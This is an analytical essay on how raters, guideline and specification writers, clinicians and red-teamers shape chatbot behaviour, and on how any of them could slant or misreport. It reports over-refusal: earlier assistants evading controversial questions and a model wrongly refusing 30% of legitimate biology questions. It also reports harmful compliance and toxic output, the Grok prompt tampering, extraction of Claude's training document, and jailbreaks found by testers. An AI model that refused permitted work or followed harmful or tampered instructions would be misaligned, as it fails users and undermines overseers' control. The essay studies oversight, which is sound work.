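OpenAI's rules put the balanced, yes and no answers above the false and insulting ones. A rater could defend ranking the false answer first only by arguing that it met all three conditions for favoring helpfulness, which is hard with such a sweeping falsehood. It would be easier with an exaggerated statistic, because OpenAI didn't define "slightly" and left its list of high-stakes subjects open-ended.

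Only 12 of the 120 ways to rank five answers without ties follow these rules, but the rules still let raters decide nearly everything that a campaigner on rent control would care about. For example, a rater could put the yes answer above the balanced one because it answers the question directly, or below it because a one-sided answer might mislead.

Raters have even more freedom in choosing between yes and no. The advice on ties doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns answers with different faults and neither of these has an obvious one. A determined rater could appeal to harm, since housing is necessary to human wellbeing and each side thinks the other's policy damages it. Otherwise the rater has to decide which answer they would rather receive. A supporter of rent control might well prefer the yes answer, and would be following OpenAI's instructions by choosing it.

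These rules applied to the final evaluations. While labeling the training data, raters had put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI revised the instructions as the project went on. With helpfulness first, a rater could more easily justify ranking even the false answer above the balanced one. The published excerpt therefore probably understates the discretion raters had when shaping the model.

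### Anthropic's reliance on intuition

Anthropic gave its workers less guidance in 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted to test their training methods rather than settle what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and they thought human feedback was most useful for things people find easy to judge but hard to define. They hoped that a variety of intuitions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

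The researchers still set some limits by telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asking them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. But they didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In the rent control example, a worker could have defended any ranking of the balanced, yes and no answers, and could have missed the false claim in good faith.

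Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this kind of latitude. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew on the public's views to write rules for a chatbot. For each pair of answers in a dataset, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answer better fit each principle. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

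- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one answer and some favor the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

In the rent control example, comparing the balanced answer with the false one would probably be a case of consensus. Comparing the balanced answer with the "yes" answer would be a case of conflict if the principles called for both directness and balance, and comparing "yes" with "no" would be a case of indifference. Under this scheme, a rater has no discretion in cases of consensus and unlimited discretion in cases of indifference.

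Principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs in two similar public datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Where the principles agreed, the human label went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Random guessing would go against them 50% of the time, so Anthropic's figure would result if workers had guessed on 58% of the pairs where the principles agreed and followed the principles on the rest.

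The workers had never seen the principles, so it would be wrong to call their labels violations. The consensus was also GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, and it could rest on a single one if the other 20 favored neither option. Still, the result shows that people's intuitions can differ greatly from a plausible set of rules.

Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that new principles may leave fewer cases where no principle favors either answer, but are likely to create more conflicts between principles. A rule favoring direct answers would, on its own, settle the choice between the yes answer and the balanced one, as would a rule favoring balance. If a guideline contains both rules and doesn't rank them, the rater can pick either answer.

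### What agreement rates can measure

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63%, in a sample of about 320. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

OpenAI's longer instructions may explain part of the ten-point gap, but the studies also differed in other ways. OpenAI's figure compares raters with other raters, while Anthropic's compares workers with researchers. OpenAI chose its raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, which Anthropic did not do. The prompts and answers also differed, and people agree less often when two answers are close in quality. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even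 with sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%.

An agreement rate also doesn't show where raters have discretion. Raters would agree 73% of the time if the guideline completely settled 46% of comparisons and they tossed a coin on the rest, or if every comparison split them 84 to 16. In the first case, a dishonest rater could slant more than half the work without standing out, and would do so on near-ties, where one vote counts most, whereas in the second the majority would outvote the same rater every time.

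*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that low agreement can mean that the task is ambiguous, that several readings are valid, or that the raters are inconsistent. Only the first two give an honest rater discretion. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), agreement among students varied so much in some batches that the researchers concluded the students had misread the guideline. The researchers added a warning to the screen before crowdworkers did the task.

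High agreement can mislead too. In the same study, a language model gave nearly identical labels each time it received the same prompt, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Raters who share a political outlook could likewise agree on a question that the guideline leaves to their judgment.

### Experiments that change the wording

A better test gives similar people the same items and changes only the instructions. Röttger and colleagues did this with hate speech, and detailed criteria eliminated about three quarters of the disagreement seen with a short definition. Most posts received one particular label, so chance would have produced around 70% agreement, barely less than raters reached with the short definition. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.15 with the short definition to 0.78 with the detailed criteria. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about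 much the same posts as those who gave their personal opinions.

Examples may not make up for vague wording. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers were given different versions of instructions for highlighting the words that mattered most in short texts. Vague versions produced highly variable highlights, even when the researchers added examples. The most precise version produced the shortest highlights, as intended.

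Neither experiment involved comparing chatbot answers. Criteria for whether a tweet is hateful are much easier to write than criteria for which of two essays on rent control is better. The participants also had no known reason to look for loopholes, so the results show how much wording can reduce honest disagreement. Wording may be less effective at restraining a rater with an agenda.

### Contested topics in recent guidelines

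Developers rarely publish the labeling guidelines for current chatbots, though some have leaked. Google does publish its instructions for people who rate search results. Its *General Guidelines* (2025) forbid ratings based on "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". Raters must instead follow the instructions and examples, use their best judgment and represent the cultural standards of their locale. But if a city is divided over rent control, both sides could claim to represent the city's standards.

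Google also requires raters to apply the strictest quality standards to pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could do serious harm. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* reports that one category used to cover topics that could hurt groups of people or trust in public institutions. The September 2025 edition names government and civics, and Search Engine Journal reports that it covers elections. The standards limit raters' freedom to approve an unreliable page about a ballot measure, but raters must still decide which of two reliable pages is better.

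Apple's guideline is closer to chatbot training. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document, dated January 2025, for people who judge a digital assistant's answers. Raters score each answer on instruction-following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, then compare two answers. They must rank truthful and safe answers above misleading or harmful ones.

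The separate scores limit a rater's discretion in a way that a single vote can't. The rating software rejects the top satisfaction score for any answer the rater has marked as less than fully truthful, badly written or even slightly harmful. A rater who wanted to give the top score to the false answer about economists would therefore also have to mark it fully truthful, and anyone could check that claim.

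Apple's raters also consider whether an answer is free of unnecessary opinion, which favors the balanced answer on rent control. But a rater could argue that an opinion is necessary when the user asks for one. Apple's guidelines include a "maybe harmful" grade for cases that need judgment and context, and Search Engine Land reports that Apple suggests raters ask which answer they would rather receive. Whether the guidance is eight words or 170 pages long, the choice between yes and no still depends on a question close to the one OpenAI used in 2022.

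Vendors such as Surge AI have their own rules. Futurism, citing the magazine *Inc.*, describes safety guidelines that Surge AI last updated in July 2024, covering subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. The guidelines leave contractors with difficult decisions to make.

### Whether detail gives a dishonest rater cover

A detailed guideline might help a dishonest rater by supplying rules to use as excuses, which the bare instruction "choose the better answer" does not. A rater who wants to mark down the balanced answer on rent control could call it too long, object to a technical term or find a questionable supporting detail. With six scores to fill in, the rater can nearly always find some flaw to cite.

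Under a vague guideline, a rater can fully defend a label by saying "I thought it was better." Detailed rules make a rater's excuses more convincing, but they usually leave fewer labels that need excusing, provided that the rules don't conflict.

Detailed guidelines also make unexplained disagreement easier to notice. Suppose a rater reverses 10% of their labels at random, and a reviewer compares 200 of the rater's labels with another person's. If honest people agree 94% of the time, as in Röttger's group with detailed criteria, the rater's expected agreement falls to about 85%, well outside the usual chance variation of about 3 points. If honest people agree only 74% of the time, it falls to about 69%, within the usual variation of about 6 points.

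A clever rater could slant only the comparisons that the guideline leaves open and still keep a normal agreement rate. To do so, they would have to apply the rules selectively, for instance by penalizing length only in answers that oppose rent control. Separate scores for length and truthfulness would record this pattern, but a simple vote for the better answer would not. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a single label and weaker for hundreds, but there seems to be no experiment in which people tried to slant their labels under both vague and detailed guidelines.

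### How influence moves to the writer

Suppose OpenAI had added a sentence to its instructions telling raters to prefer answers that make no recommendation on contested public policy. The balanced answer on rent control would then have to come first, and the number of defensible rankings would fall from 12 to 4. If the sentence had instead told raters to prefer answers that make a clear recommendation, the balanced answer would have to come third, again leaving 4 defensible rankings. Both sentences would limit raters equally, but chatbots trained on the resulting rankings would behave in opposite ways.

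The average InstructGPT rater made 2.5% of the comparisons, but whoever wrote a sentence in the labeling guidelines could influence all of them. Google has more than 10,000 search raters working from a common set of guidelines, so a change in wording reaches all of them, while the average rater contributes at most 0.01% of the ratings.

Changes to labeling guidelines can be politically sensitive. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI, vaccines* summarizes a Politico investigation that compared two versions of the guidelines for about 200 people working on Apple's models at the vendor TransPerfect in Barcelona. According to the investigation, in March 2025 Apple added vaccines, elections, Gaza, Taiwan, and diversity, equity and inclusion policies to a list of sensitive topics, and removed sections on intolerance and systemic racism.

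Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said it regularly updates the topics its vendors use to evaluate its models. TransPerfect also denied the report, saying it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed policy. 9to5Mac notes that Apple didn't deny the specific edits. Whatever the updates were for, they came more than once a week, so a rater could also give a wrong label innocently by following last week's rules.

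Strict rules therefore give raters less power to slant the labels and rule-writers more. Röttger and colleagues argue, though, that a detailed guideline makes the belief behind a dataset visible, so people can challenge it. Anyone can read Google's search manual, but Apple had marked its 170 pages of guidelines confidential.

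## The people who write guidelines and specifications

Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They concluded that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences and, "by proxy", to OpenAI's. A researcher's reply could have more influence than one rater's verdict on a borderline answer, because it could change how every rater judged similar answers, even if it was never added to the written guidelines.

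A bigger decision was to have all raters put helpfulness first when they worked on the training data, the reverse of the order in the final evaluations. This may help explain why InstructGPT usually followed users' instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

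Another instruction seems to have had an effect its writers didn't intend. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. The trained model then hedged on simple questions, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspect that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to reward it too.

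### A list of principles in place of raters

In 2022 Anthropic took human raters out of one part of training altogether. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and used a short list of written principles to make it harmless as well. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behavior. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
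2. A prewritten request tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy.
3. A second request tells the model to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The cycle can repeat with other principles, drawn at random. The developer then trains a model on the final versions.
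4. That model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the better one under a given principle.
5. The judge's choices, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, train the reward model.

Nobody labeled answers as harmful for this training. If each AI comparison used one of ten principles chosen at random, each principle would apply to about 10% of the harmlessness comparisons, four times the average InstructGPT contractor's share of the data.

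The researchers chose roughly ten principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes". They thought a larger group of stakeholders should later redo the work.

The researchers also used the method to overrule their raters. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their ratings often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai and colleagues wanted one that would explain its objections instead. Crowdworkers preferred the new model to those trained on human judgments of harm, but the researchers had told them to favor the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the result partly reflects the researchers' own standard.

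Replacing raters with an AI judge also makes it quicker to change the rules. Bai and colleagues list this among their reasons for developing the method, since a developer who rewrites a principle doesn't need to collect new human labels. Dozens of people have to see a new guideline for human raters, and they might question it or tell someone about it. Fewer people need to see a change to an AI judge's instructions, though the writer depends on how the judge interprets them.

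### How specifications enter training now

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long essay called Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the document to produce training data for future models. The data include conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave and says all other training and instructions should be consistent with it.

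OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do. The company trains models toward the target with different techniques for different kinds of behavior, then tests them against it. Much of the drafting simplifies policies that other teams have worked out, so the person who writes a sentence may not have made the decision behind it.

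Neither company can make a model behave exactly as its document says. OpenAI points out that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a narrow rule could have broad effects. If Claude were taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and behave that way elsewhere. A sentence that a writer with an agenda added to change answers on one subject could likewise change the model's behavior on others, where colleagues might notice.

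### Who writes and approves them

Claude's constitution has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. It also lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as authors, along with "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Anthropic published it on January 21, 2026, and the same document was still on its website in late November. The acknowledgments thank external reviewers without naming or counting them.

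More people write the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that dozens have written parts of it, that anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The latest, on August 18, clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do.

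Each rater's votes in InstructGPT's pool of 40 were combined with the other raters' votes, but a sentence in an approved specification isn't offset by other votes, even if the specification has dozens of writers. Colleagues who disagree with the sentence have to object earlier, when they read the draft. A writer whose colleagues trust them and rarely object could have far more influence than their share of the text suggests.

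### Asking people outside the company

OpenAI has asked the public about model behavior in several ways. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* describes funding ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications, to develop methods for collecting public input. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people, whose comments led to some changes in the Model Spec.

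OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later consultation in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the researchers compared its rankings with those of the participants, who didn't review the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

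That 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The comparison may therefore have overstated how closely the document matched public opinion.

A small group also decided what to do with the responses. In one procedure, a researcher reviewed them and proposed changes to the Spec, and in another, a reasoning model did. Participants could show the writers where the public disagreed with them, but OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

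Anthropic sought input on its constitution from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it does not say how many experts it consulted. In March 2026 it published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users, described in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. Anthropic asked them what they wanted and feared from AI, not what the constitution should contain. The public had a more direct role in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for which a team that included Anthropic researchers trained a model on principles drawn from public input.

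### Whether a writer can misreport

Strategic misreporting means departing from what the developer asked for, so the term doesn't fit the people who decide what to ask for. An instruction such as "prefer balanced answers" can be unwise or unpopular, but it can't be a false report because its writer isn't reporting on anything. The nearest equivalent is departing from what the writer's employer or the public has been led to expect.

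Suppose colleagues ask a specification writer who supports rent control for a rule about local ballot measures. The writer proposes that the model begin with the effects on current residents. This would favor rent control, because current tenants benefit most visibly while some of the costs fall on people who haven't moved to the city yet. If the writer explains this and the reviewers approve the rule anyway, other people may dislike the policy, but nobody has deceived the company. A writer who tells the reviewers that the order is only for clarity has misled them in much the same way as a dishonest rater.

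Reviewers who notice that a proposed rule is slanted can reject it without knowing why the writer proposed it, which gives them an advantage over someone checking a rater's labels. Writers also have less need to lie than raters do. At OpenAI, an employee who wants the model to behave differently can propose a change openly, while a rater usually cannot.

A company could also publish one specification and train its models on another. That would deceive the public even if every employee involved was following instructions. The organization would have made that decision, though, rather than an individual acting alone.

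### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently departed from what the company had approved. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

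xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies. It also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

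The prompt was a system prompt, a set of instructions that a company gives a finished model along with the user's message. Changing it doesn't alter the trained network. A system prompt takes effect as soon as the company deploys it, and removing it ends its direct effect. Companies also use system prompts for ordinary changes. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI updated one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

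A change to a specification used in training takes effect more slowly, because the developer has to generate new data, train a model on it, test the model and release it. Someone might notice the problem at any of these stages. But once the model has learned the behavior, deleting the sentence from the specification won't remove it. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. The Grok incident therefore shows what an insider can do with access to a live product, and is only indirect evidence of what a specification writer could do.

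The Grok incident is also weak evidence about people acting alone. xAI didn't identify who made the change or explain their motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The account comes from xAI, which had a reason to describe the change as breaking its rules rather than following from them.

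If xAI's account is accurate, the incident supports the premise about influence, since one instruction changed answers across a large social network with no other votes to outweigh it. It counts against the premise about getting caught, since users noticed within hours when Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction that changed only its answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Known incidents are likely to be clumsy, so they can't show how often someone makes a subtle change.

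xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company promised stricter review and posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But in July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, as saying that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Even an instruction that reviewers have approved can have effects they didn't foresee.

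### What the checks can catch

Publishing a specification lets outsiders distinguish behavior the developer intended from mistakes in training. If Claude advised a user how to vote on a ballot measure, for example, the user could check its constitution for a rule that explained the advice. This check is easier with strict rules. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate good judgment instead, and accept that this makes the model's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate.

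Published documents also cover only part of what guides a model. Anthropic can give Claude further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution. OpenAI says the Model Spec doesn't include every internal policy distinction. A reader commenting on the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argued that publishing a specification means little unless the company also commits not to replace it with a secret one later. The reader wanted the same openness about models used only inside the company, because those models might help with its research or lobbying.

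Outsiders can occasionally find a specification that a company hasn't published. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, as Willison (2026) recounts. The document wasn't in the system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. The company published the full constitution soon afterward. But this method works only if a model has memorized the text and will repeat it when prompted.

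Internal review can stop a slanted rule before it affects anyone, if the reviewers are independent of the writer and must approve every change. OpenAI describes such an approval process in general terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to promise to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to disclose publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make quiet changes harder for everyone else, but it would also give more influence to Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors.

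Named authors face a kind of scrutiny that anonymous raters avoid. In October 2026 the *Washington Free Beacon* published *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article on the ethicists who shape Claude and their moral views. Other critics have focused on Claude's constitution itself. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* came out of a discussion among about 15 AI safety workers and fellows on the evening after the constitution's release, and asked for more openness about how Anthropic trains Claude's character. Critics can pressure a company but can't block a change.

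Behavioral tests are better at finding bad training than bad rules. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals use a small number of examples to test as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and the company reports broad improvement over time. If someone tampered with the training data so that a model recommended votes for rent control, a test based on a rule against such recommendations could catch it. If the Spec itself included a rule to recommend those votes, a model that followed it would pass. Finding that slant requires a test based on another standard, such as whether supporters and opponents of rent control both consider the answers fair.

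All these checks work best on a written document that many people can read. They would have been much less useful for a ruling in InstructGPT's chat room, which could apply to every rater without being published, formally approved or specifically tested.

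## Expert contractors and external red teams

A specification can require a chatbot to take care with users in distress, but someone still has to decide whether a particular reply to a person with mania was good. Almost any fluent reader can say which of two emails is clearer, but far fewer people can judge a psychiatric conversation or tell whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. Developers therefore hire small numbers of specialists. Qualified people may become harder to find. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that as models get better at reasoning in advanced fields, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is.

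### The clinicians behind ChatGPT's mental-health answers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one such pool. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them worked on mental health over a few months. They wrote ideal answers to prompts, analyzed the model's responses, rated the safety of different models or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, and used them in training and testing.

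Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They found that the new version of GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. An equal split among all 170 people would be about 11 responses each, but only some of them were reviewers, so the real workloads were probably larger.

Despite their expertise, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often (73%) on a different task. Because two clinicians disagree on about a quarter of responses, a single dishonest verdict looks like an ordinary difference of professional opinion.

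An ideal answer may have only one author, whereas a false rating would at least appear alongside other people's ratings. OpenAI does not say in its account whether a second clinician checked these answers or whether the people who wrote them also graded the results. If the writers were also the graders, they would have counted any slant they shared as an improvement.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in 2026, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

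### How far one rubric reaches

A rubric, unlike a comparison, can be reused. Suppose an expert writes 20 criteria for a task, and the chatbot produces 64 answers to it during training. An AI grader that checks every answer against every criterion makes 20 × 64 = 1,280 judgments from one expert's rubric. Between 4 and 24 such rubrics would match the number of comparisons that an average InstructGPT contractor supplied, which was 5,000 to 30,000.

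*Autorubric* (2026) describes a real training run on a smaller scale, in which a small open model answered each prompt eight times and an AI grader checked the answers against expert-curated criteria, an average of 7.44 per prompt. Fifty training steps of 32 prompts each come to about 95,000 judgments, and the grader cost about $12. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and it still failed some of the factual ones. That breakdown was exploratory, but it suggests that a slanted criterion about tone might change a model more easily than one about facts.

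These totals exaggerate the author's influence. The 1,280 judgments contain only 20 opinions, all about one task. If the training set has 5,000 equally weighted tasks, the rubric accounts for 0.02% of it. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, gives a sense of a normal workload. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese equivalent, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, an average of about 185 each, or 0.4% of the total.

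Within a task, however, the author of a rubric may face no opposing votes. Developers commonly add up the points for each criterion an answer meets, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, and two answers are equally good except that one meets a slanted criterion and the other doesn't. If the starting model gives both equally often and beta is 0.1, the exact solution gives these results:

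| How the slanted criterion counts | Lead in reward | How often the chatbot gives the favored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, like the other 19 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 5 points, with 1 for each of the others | 0.21 | 89% |
| Failing it cancels all credit, and both answers would otherwise score 0.8 | 0.80 | 99.97% |

The last row is based on a design in *V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions about images. An answer that commits a listed "pitfall" loses its credit for everything else. A developer who uses vetoes like this gives each person who writes a pitfall much more power than you would expect from counting the criteria.

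However, a criterion has no effect if all 64 answers meet it or none do. Yazdani and colleagues criticize fixed points partly because such points don't reflect how well a criterion separates the model's current answers.

Criteria shared across many tasks affect more grades than criteria written for one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) took the criteria physicians had written for HealthBench, an OpenAI test, and used them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria applied, 35,028 had been written for a single conversation, and the other 6,152 were uses of "consensus" criteria shared across conversations. HealthBench has 34 consensus criteria, so if all of them came up, each applied to about 180 overviews on average.

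A test set doesn't train a model, but developers use the scores to decide what to improve. It can also have an unintended slant. HealthBench tends to give higher scores to long answers because they have more chances to meet its criteria. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

### Red teams since GPT-4

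Murgia (2023) reports in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team* that OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 over six months. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on it, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, a tester would have earned roughly $1,000 to $4,000. OpenAI used their findings to "retrain" the model before release, and several security testers noticed its answers becoming much safer as they worked.

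The testers Murgia interviewed were mostly based in the United States and Europe, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African on the team. Paul Röttger, who had led the experiment on hate-speech guidelines, was also a member. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested the model in Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events than it did in English. If nobody else on the team tested it in Farsi, OpenAI relied on one person to find this problem.

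The external red team for GPT-4o was about twice as large. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Ten tested early versions of the model, 30 tested a version with some safety measures, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases.

During this testing, GPT-4o, which can speak, occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In response, OpenAI trained it to use approved voices, added a separate filter to block any others, and built a test for the problem. In some cases the company also used red-teamers' insights to generate synthetic training data, so a few human examples could become many.

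Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a round of testing, OpenAI works out which examples its policies already cover and whether those examples violate them. If no policy applies, staff must decide whether to write one or change the behavior they want from the model. A red-teamer's findings can therefore lead to a new rule, but OpenAI's staff write it.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network, a list of experts it could call on for particular projects. Members could commit as little as five hours a year. The company paid them, required them to sign non-disclosure agreements and chose who would work on each project. Its selection criteria included having no conflicts of interest, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers often have research interests or other stakes outside the work.

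The terms for outside assessment organizations are similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results, and that assessors need the company's approval to publish so that it can protect confidential information and check accuracy. The approval requirement stops assessors from publicizing false alarms about an unreleased model, but it also makes it harder for them to warn the public if the company dismisses a real danger.

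Red-teamers don't have to be credentialed specialists, and Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers in 2022 were not chosen as such. OpenAI's 2026 system cards, by contrast, focus on specialized risks and often count organizations instead of people:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.
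- For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organizations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested them separately.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-day workshop where 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped define which biological threats to plan for and how to test for them.

A count of organizations doesn't show how many people did the testing, but it suggests that testers now often work alongside colleagues who could notice an odd report. The 25 people at the workshop were more like rule-writers, because a threat they left out might never be tested.

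### Invented, exaggerated and missing findings

If one red-teamer reports a real failure that 49 others missed, the developer can still act on it in full. A single red-teamer therefore has considerable power to get a restriction added. Preventing a restriction is harder, because anyone else on the team might report the same failure.

A chemist who wants chatbots to stop discussing pesticides could report a dangerous answer that the model never gave. OpenAI asks testers to document what they entered, what the model produced and often how serious they think it is, so staff can try to reproduce the failure. Staff need to try many times because a model's answers vary. If a real failure occurs 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 attempts.

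The chemist would do better to report a real answer and exaggerate the danger. Staff could reproduce the answer, but only another chemist could dispute how much it would help a poisoner. OpenAI also asks panels of experts to try out biological scenarios on a model that never refuses, then score how much it would help a novice. These scores inform release decisions, and rerunning the model isn't enough to verify them.

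Tests on harmless requests offer some protection against exaggerated danger, because they show when a model has become too cautious. In one of OpenAI's tests of legitimate biology questions, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Withholding a finding is much harder to detect. Suppose a security researcher who tests a chatbot also uses it for legitimate work, and doesn't report a weakness for fear that reporting it would make the chatbot refuse more often. That would be strategic misreporting. Saving the finding for a paper or a business would also break the tester's obligations, but it wouldn't be strategic misreporting, because the aim isn't to influence the model's behavior.

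When a tester keeps quiet, the developer has to hope that someone else finds the weakness. If each of the other testers has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that they all miss it depends heavily on how many there are:

| Other testers who might find the failure | Chance that all of them miss it |
|---|---|
| 2, if few people know the field | 81% |
| 9, as in the first phase for GPT-4o | 39% |
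| 64, as in the third phase | 0.1% |

A researcher who withholds a weakness can plausibly claim to have missed it if someone else finds it later. The AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A developer could plant a known weakness in a test version and see who reports it, but testers who recognized the planted weakness could report it and still withhold others.

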